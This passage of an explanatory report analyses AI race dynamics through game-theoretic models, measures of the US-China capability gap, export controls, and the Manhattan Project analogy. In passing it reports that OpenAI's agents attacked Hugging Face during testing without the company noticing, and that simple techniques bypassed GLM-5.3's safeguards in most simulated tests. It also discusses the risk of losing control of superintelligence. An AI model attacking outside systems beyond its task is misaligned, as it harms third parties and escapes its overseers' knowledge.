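The boundaries also depend on the size of the risk. If each racer creates a risk of *r*, they are 1/(2r) − 1 and 1/(2r) − 1/2. A 5% risk raises them to 9 and 9.5, and a 30% risk lowers them to about 0.67 and 1.17. How much pausing reduces the risk matters too. If a state that paused still created a 5% risk, compared with 15% for a racer, the boundaries would rise to 3.75 and 4.25.

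In the stag hunt, whether a state should pause depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose *C* is 2.5. Pausing is better than racing by 0.025 if the rival pauses, but worse by 0.0425 if the rival races. A state should therefore pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. The more a state fears catastrophe, the less sure it has to be, so the threshold falls from 85% at a *C* of 2.4 to 24% at 2.7.

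### How much danger does a second racer add?

The stag hunt covers only a narrow range of *C* in this example because a second racer nearly doubles the danger, from 15% to 27.75%. The value of *C* at which racing alone looks too dangerous is therefore close to the value at which joining a race does. Published models mostly assume that a second racer adds little or no danger, which makes the range much wider.

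In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

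and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. A policy can therefore change the game by sharing the benefits of AGI, which brings *A* and *B* closer together, or by making haste less useful for winning. But since *c* does not rise when a second country accelerates, no danger is ever great enough to make a country hold back against a rival that is already racing.

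The LessWrong post makes a similar assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If winning is worth *W* and doom costs *D*, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds

W / (W + D)

That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses when both sides pause. But a state that fears losing more needs more confidence that its rival will pause before it will do the same. If the risk of doom is 15% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good would have to be 63% sure that its rival will pause. If it thinks losing is five times as bad, it would have to be 84% sure. People who warn about a rival's victory can therefore make a race more likely even when neither side wants one.

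### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues use most of these elements in a model of two states deciding whether to impose a moratorium on superintelligence. One state may lead in capability. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale as in the simplified example, and *σ* is technological uncertainty. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state has none.

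The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction is often about 5%, but they give higher figures for catastrophes more broadly. Under the moratorium, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. The model is therefore more useful for understanding careful development than a ban.

The model produces four "worlds", depending on these variables:

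- In **Preemption**, the only stable outcome is that both states race. This is most likely when they are close in capability and do not fear catastrophe enough.
- In **Trust**, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

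For two equal states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these boundaries:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption if C is below | Safe Harmony if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Trust lies between the two boundaries and covers a far wider range than in the simplified example, mainly because only the winner's precautions count. When one state is already racing, a second racer raises the total risk only from about 12% to 15% (with an uncertainty of 0.1).

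A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain because states have less to fear from losing. Uncertainty also helps, because a state gains less by cutting corners when the outcome depends more on luck. Roussel and colleagues model this as uncertainty about who will win. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

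A clear lead makes the leader more cautious but the laggard more likely to keep racing. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. Once *C* exceeds 1.35, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. If the leader pauses, the laggard would still race until *C* reached 3.56. This partly supports the race argument's claim that rivals would not follow, but between these two values of *C* the leader is better off slowing down even if its rival does not.

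Roussel and colleagues admit that the range of conditions for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Both show that governments were paying attention, but they are little evidence that governments fear catastrophe more than losing the race. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

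### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is the best-known early model of an AI race. Any number of teams can compete. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Teams also feel a degree of enmity towards each other, and at full enmity a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

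With full enmity and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness can harm it only if it wins. A team with one chance in five of winning has less reason to be careful than a team with one chance in two, but it gains just as much from a small increase in its score. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

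Information adds danger because a leader that discovers a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing must all choose the same moderate level of precaution. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, though full information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

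This seems to count against the outside audits and disclosure that advocates of pacing want, but teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. Teams may rush if they know a rival is close behind, but they may also hold back if they know it has slowed down. A 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also examines how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects their investment in safety.

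A pause that two states could keep can also fail when more states are involved. In the simplified example with three equal states, each has only a one-in-three chance of winning if all of them pause, so a state does better by racing alone until *C* reaches 3.44, compared with 2.33 for two states. With five states, the threshold rises to 4.33. At a *C* of 2.5, two states could both pause, but with three states, two would race and one would stay out, because a third racer would add too much danger for too small a chance of winning.

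Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect among companies. Dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. This supports the race argument's account of why companies don't stop, but it also suggests that mergers or rules on resources could reduce the danger.

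### Pacing over time

Real developers can change speed in response to each other, unlike players who choose once. Abraham and colleagues consider a repeated version of the game in which AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint while AGI is distant, provided that both countries do better in the meantime at the baseline than under mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that accelerates may win before its rival can punish it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the US-China race as a series of games, and finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

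*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model closest to current proposals for pacing. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete halt to full speed, and can change speed at any time. The capability frontier is the level of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as the gap widens.

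A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The results depend on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
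- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

The lower boundary is the profit growth that both firms give up by moving at the safety speed together. The upper one is larger because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. Suppose that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by 20%, that a year of its rival's work lowers them by 15%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. With a constant hazard, the boundaries are 2.5% and 10% a year. If safety research sped up to three quarters of full speed, they would fall to 1.25% and 5%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth.

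In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down, because its rival may keep racing. When both firms do pace themselves, the leader lets the follower catch up, and both then move at the safety speed. The leader will do this only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much growth while it waited, and its existing models would meanwhile keep creating danger. Firms that want to pace each other therefore have a reason to start early.

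Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for months that a company has sped up. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a three-month lead before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. The delay doesn't matter if the hazard is very low, because pacing fails anyway, or very high, because firms pace without having to watch each other. With the profit figures above, a hazard of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, pacing can survive a delay of up to about eleven months. At a 5% hazard, the limit is nearly five years.

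This part of the model assumes that AI creates no danger until its developer deploys it, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, suggests that the danger can start earlier. Secret racing can therefore cause a disaster as well as give a firm an unfair lead. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the public's losses. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China too, but governments want other things besides profit, such as security.

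### When rivals disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that, in the simplified example, one state puts *C* at 2 and the other at 2.6. The less worried state will race whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but it does better to race against a rival that is racing, so both race. If the more worried state puts *C* at 4, it pauses and lets its rival win. The chance of catastrophe is then 15%, compared with 27.75% if both race.

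Mistaken beliefs can do as much harm as real disagreement, and expecting a race could start one. For example, if both states put *C* at 2.6 but each thinks the other puts it at 2, both will race. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that its belief was correct.

In such cases, evidence about the danger can be as valuable as a treaty. If the less worried state raised its estimate of *C* from 2 to 2.6, both states could pause. But every state gains if its rival pauses, so a warning from a rival looks self-serving. A government is more likely to believe evidence that its own scientists can reproduce.

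In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model distrust between two firms. Each can stop developing AI only once, permanently, and suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. A real rival could behave like the type that never stops without being irrational, as a state with a *C* of 2 does in the simplified example.

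Detecting a rival's decision quickly usually makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, racing forever can be stable, even between firms that would both have stopped if they could observe each other. But faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring may therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, until detection is fast enough to overcome this temptation.

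### Who is actually choosing?

The models of international races treat a state as one rational player, but several people and organisations make its decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president is also playing a domestic game, with an election every four years. Voters may notice a lost lead in AI before the election, while a catastrophe might come long afterwards. A president could therefore race even if the country would be better off pausing. Public fear of AI could instead push a president towards pausing.

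Leaders also have personal stakes. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that superintelligence might save an individual decision-maker from ageing and death. Such a person could accept more risk than the public would. Whether a state races depends on the value its leaders assign to *C*, which nobody can calculate from the state's interests alone.

A government may also not know what its own developers are doing. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so its government could hardly have known. In the models, a state that chooses to pause does so, but a real government can offer its rival a believable pause only if it can make its own companies comply.

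## Who is ahead, and what would the winner of an AI race win?

In the games above, a state's best choice depends on how close its rival is and how much the winner gains. Researchers can roughly measure how close the rival is, but they can only guess how much the winner would gain. The race argument also assumes that both sides want the same prize.

### How far behind is China?

Most measures of the gap compare the best open-weight model, usually a Chinese one, with the best closed American model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a scale from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.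 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

The figure depends on the date. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was only 64 days, and it then grew by a day each day. Moonshot had offered paid access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so one could also put the gap at 52 days. Averages over several months are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

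The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores on this index come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

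These figures may understate the American lead, partly because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions.

The measures also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the real gap depends on how long each side holds its models back. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six.

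China is much further behind in compute. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect Huawei's data centre to stay far behind until at least 2028.

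Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they use more compute than China contains. They still have far fewer chips than the leaders, yet they have stayed within months of them, which suggests that following takes much less compute than leading. That may change if AI systems take over most AI research, because a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many artificial researchers. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies could soon match today's American models, but it gives little reason to think they could pull far ahead with the chips they have.

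### What does the follower get from the leader?

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China. Whether it would depends on what Chinese developers get from the United States and whether they would still get it during a slowdown.

Chips are the most obvious factor in who is ahead. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. But Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the American government has not always acted as if it were in a race.

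Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China and the outputs of American models. He adds that the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

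The controls may not last in their present form. Washington could trade them away in a deal with China or enforce them strictly, but something in between is more likely, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

The outputs of American models matter because developers can train weaker models on them, a practice called distillation. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this. After Anthropic strengthened its defences in 2026, Chinese companies released no major model for about two months, and many people took this as proof of the accusation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had credited the strength of its previous model, Kimi K3, to its own architectural inventions.

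One successful model refutes the claim that Chinese developers can only copy. But it does not show that copying is unimportant, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected before the defences improved. Going two months without a major release does not prove that Chinese developers depend on copying either, since companies often go that long between releases.

If an American laboratory slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but they would still have their chips, and there might be more chips left for others to buy.

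A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much copying could matter. Suppose the leader advances at speed *s*, and the follower at speed *a* by its own efforts. The follower also copies, which closes a fraction *k* of the gap *G* each month. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = s − a − kG

and settles at

G = (s − a) / k

If progress at the leader's present speed counts as one month per month, *s* is now 1. Suppose the gap has settled at three months, and that the follower would go half as fast without copying. Copying must then close a sixth of the gap each month. If the leader slowed by a quarter, the gap would shrink towards a month and a half, and the follower would eventually slow by a quarter too. The table gives the results for other values of *a*:

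| Follower's speed without copying, as a share of the leader's present speed | If the leader slows by a quarter | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | gap shrinks to 2.1 months | follower catches up in 6 months |
| 50% | gap shrinks to 1.5 months | follower catches up in 4.2 months |
| 80% | follower catches up in 2 years | follower catches up in 3.3 months |
| 100% | follower catches up in 1 year | follower catches up in 3 months |

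Slowing down is therefore much less risky for the leader than stopping. If a leader with a three-month lead slowed by a quarter, even a follower that needed no help from the leader would take a year to catch up. A follower that depended on the leader would never catch up, as long as the leader moved faster than the follower could alone. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up within six months in every case.

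Nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would advance without copying. Chip controls reduce that speed, so they give American companies more room to slow down, as Amodei argued in January. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build up its own chip industry, which could make it less dependent later.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that companies have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that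 one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry settles the final list, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

These rules are mild, but they suggest Beijing thinks its companies have something worth copying. If Beijing later stopped them from publishing model weights, American developers would lose access to Chinese ideas, and outsiders would find it much harder to measure the gap.

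### What is China trying to build?

A country can compete hard in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. It might want cheaper factories, better hospitals, more capable weapons or a larger share of the software market. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

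China's published policy mostly fits his view. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes the use of AI across the economy, with a target of more than 90% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Rendall and colleagues, who also doubt that China is racing, add that it has not adopted the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. The draft export controls slightly weaken the point about secrecy, though a government running a secret crash programme would be unlikely to simplify licences for open-source models.

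Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company's goal is AGI. These statements may be partly meant to attract investors and engineers, but the same could be said of similar statements by American executives, which people usually take seriously.

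The Chinese government may not share Alibaba's aim, but it could enter a race without planning one, by letting its companies compete. American companies were competing to build AGI long before the White House declared a race. The Chinese government's own aims still matter a great deal, because it could stop its companies more easily than an American president could stop American ones.

China's small share of the world's AI chips makes a large secret project harder to run. But that share is small partly because of American export controls, so it is better evidence of what China can do than of what its leaders want.

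If Beijing mainly wants to deploy AI, it would give up less under a ban on superintelligence than proponents of the race argument assume. It might still reject limits on ordinary models, because Chinese factories and hospitals would use them. Its aims could also change quickly, since the same engineers and data centres can be used to deploy AI or to pursue superintelligence. American officials give it reasons to reconsider, such as President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

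### Would a lead of months be decisive?

A three-month lead in most technologies would not let one country dominate another. People who expect such a lead to be decisive in AI rely on a prediction like Aschenbrenner's, that AI will bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leader might then learn to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that its rival could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation.

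The gap that researchers measure today is a weak basis for expecting a decisive advantage. If AI sped up military technology tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. That is far less than the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead. For three months to equal 25 years, the speed-up would have to be a hundredfold. With the two-year lead he wants America to build, a speed-up of about twelve times would be enough.

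However, the American lead could grow from months to years if American AI systems began to improve themselves before Chinese ones could. But faster research would not immediately produce weapons. Engineers would still have to test and manufacture them, and armed forces would have to learn to use them. A country with a three-month lead might lose it before building anything decisive.

Nuclear weapons would make it especially hard for the winner to dominate its rivals. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If an American attack could destroy each with 99% reliability, about six would survive on average, enough to destroy several cities. An American president would also have to trust a new, untested system to be that reliable. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.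 Other scholars reply that people guessing at a superintelligence's limits are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason for humility about whether deterrence would hold, and equally about whether the winner would dominate everyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Spies could steal a model or the methods behind it, so the winner's advantage might be brief. They argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe and undermine safety research, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

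One recent lead is a small test of how long such advantages last. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's model had strong abilities of the same kind and that anyone could download it. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

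Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. Still, the episode suggests that a few months' lead can be valuable without being decisive. The lead gave defenders time to repair software before it ended. Superintelligence might be different, but anyone who expects that has to explain why copying and theft, which work so well now, would stop working.

The race argument depends on the claim that rivals can catch up quickly, which makes it too risky for the leader to slow down, but also on the claim that whoever wins will stay ahead. Both can be true only if there is some threshold after which rivals can no longer catch up. A sudden burst of recursive self-improvement could be such a threshold. If AI improves more gradually, then the easier it is for China to catch up with America now, the easier it should be for America to catch up with China later.

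### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to defeat, war and loss of control. Advocates of racing stress the danger of defeat, but the United States might start a race and lose it.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, leaving less time for people to think in a crisis. They would also find it hard to judge who was stronger, because AI systems are much harder to count than missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. And if one government feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack or sabotage the rival's project first.

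Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last scenario. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, which makes any attack extremely dangerous. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, where TSMC makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Leaders' belief in a decisive advantage could start a war just as easily if it were false.

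If humans lost control of AI, neither country would win. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who dread defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. A race would also encourage secrecy, making it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then negotiate a safety agreement. The plan assumes that China would not attack before America won, and that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would make safety a priority, although they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

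They recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share without revealing how to build better models. But where sharing is possible, China's ability to learn from American work would make both countries safer.

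The possibility of losing control of AI also affects how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose a Chinese project that won by hurrying had a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI and, if it did, a 20% chance that its lead would be decisive. Only 10% of Chinese victories would then bring lasting Chinese dominance. Another 40% would leave China ahead in a continuing rivalry, and in the other 50% nobody would control the AI, just as if an American project had lost control.

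## How well does the Manhattan Project analogy fit AI?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Advocates of racing cite it as proof that a government can win a technological race if it spends enough money quickly enough. Critics of racing cite it because its scientists set out to build a bomb before Germany did, when Germany was not building one.

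### What Americans have proposed

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for an AI Manhattan Project in November 2024. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The plan was more modest than its name, with Congress funding multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation did not mention a secret laboratory or government ownership of the result.

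Congress has not created the programme, and the USCC has since recommended other measures as well. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* includes a proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

Aschenbrenner's version is closer to the original Manhattan Project. In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the leading laboratories to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. His deadline has not passed, but in December 2026 the companies still own and run their models, and the accord they signed at the White House in September relies on voluntary controls.

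In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data to AI models for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to take part. The order creates a science programme and does not set a goal of building AGI, so despite the comparison it is weak evidence that the American government has joined a race to superintelligence.

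### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the physicists who worked on the American bomb had fled the Nazis and had good reason to fear what their former colleagues might build.

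Germany started research, but early in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work, according to the historian Mark Walker. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled being surprised by how little money the scientists wanted. Germany kept a small reactor programme, but its last reactor never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States greatly expanded its own project in 1942.

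The Americans took more than two years to find this out. In late 1943 they set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

The premise that the rival would carry on was therefore false from 1942, but the Americans could not safely have assumed so at the time. Their mistake shows that one side can keep racing long after the other has stopped. It also suggests that governments should look early for evidence about a rival's programme. The Alsos mission did not begin until about a year after General Leslie Groves took charge of building the bomb.

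The Manhattan Project was also secret. German leaders did not know how large it was, so it gave them no reason to reconsider their own plans. A publicly announced race to AGI could give China such a reason.

### Why the work continued

Goudsmit wrote in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that he told an army officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would not have to use their bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

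Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. He left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and he appears to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether their predictions were right, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

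Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified that its scientists never worked harder to speed up their work than after the surrender. They tested a bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

The Manhattan Project had motives other than fear of Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing it discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The money spent also created pressure to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's war mobilisation office, warned him that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. AI companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars face similar pressure from investors, so they might not slow down even if they had proof that China was not racing.

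### The Soviet bomb and the Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union, an American ally during the war, did join the race. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it. But Stalin made the Soviet project a top priority only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Four years later his scientists tested a close copy of the American design, though Groves had predicted that they might need 20 years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet physicists and factories could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. By that estimate, spying saved them two or three years.

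In June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the government that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. A panel that included Oppenheimer replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

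The United States then offered to share control while it was the only country with the bomb. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. America would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no country could veto penalties for violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed because neither side would accept the other's order.

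That failure counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards. The Soviet government saw the American offer as a way to keep it permanently behind, and chose to catch up instead. However, America had only about nine bombs in 1946, too few to force the Soviet Union to accept. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the leader much more power over its rivals.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

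In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist there, soon found that this was extremely unlikely.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the fuller calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

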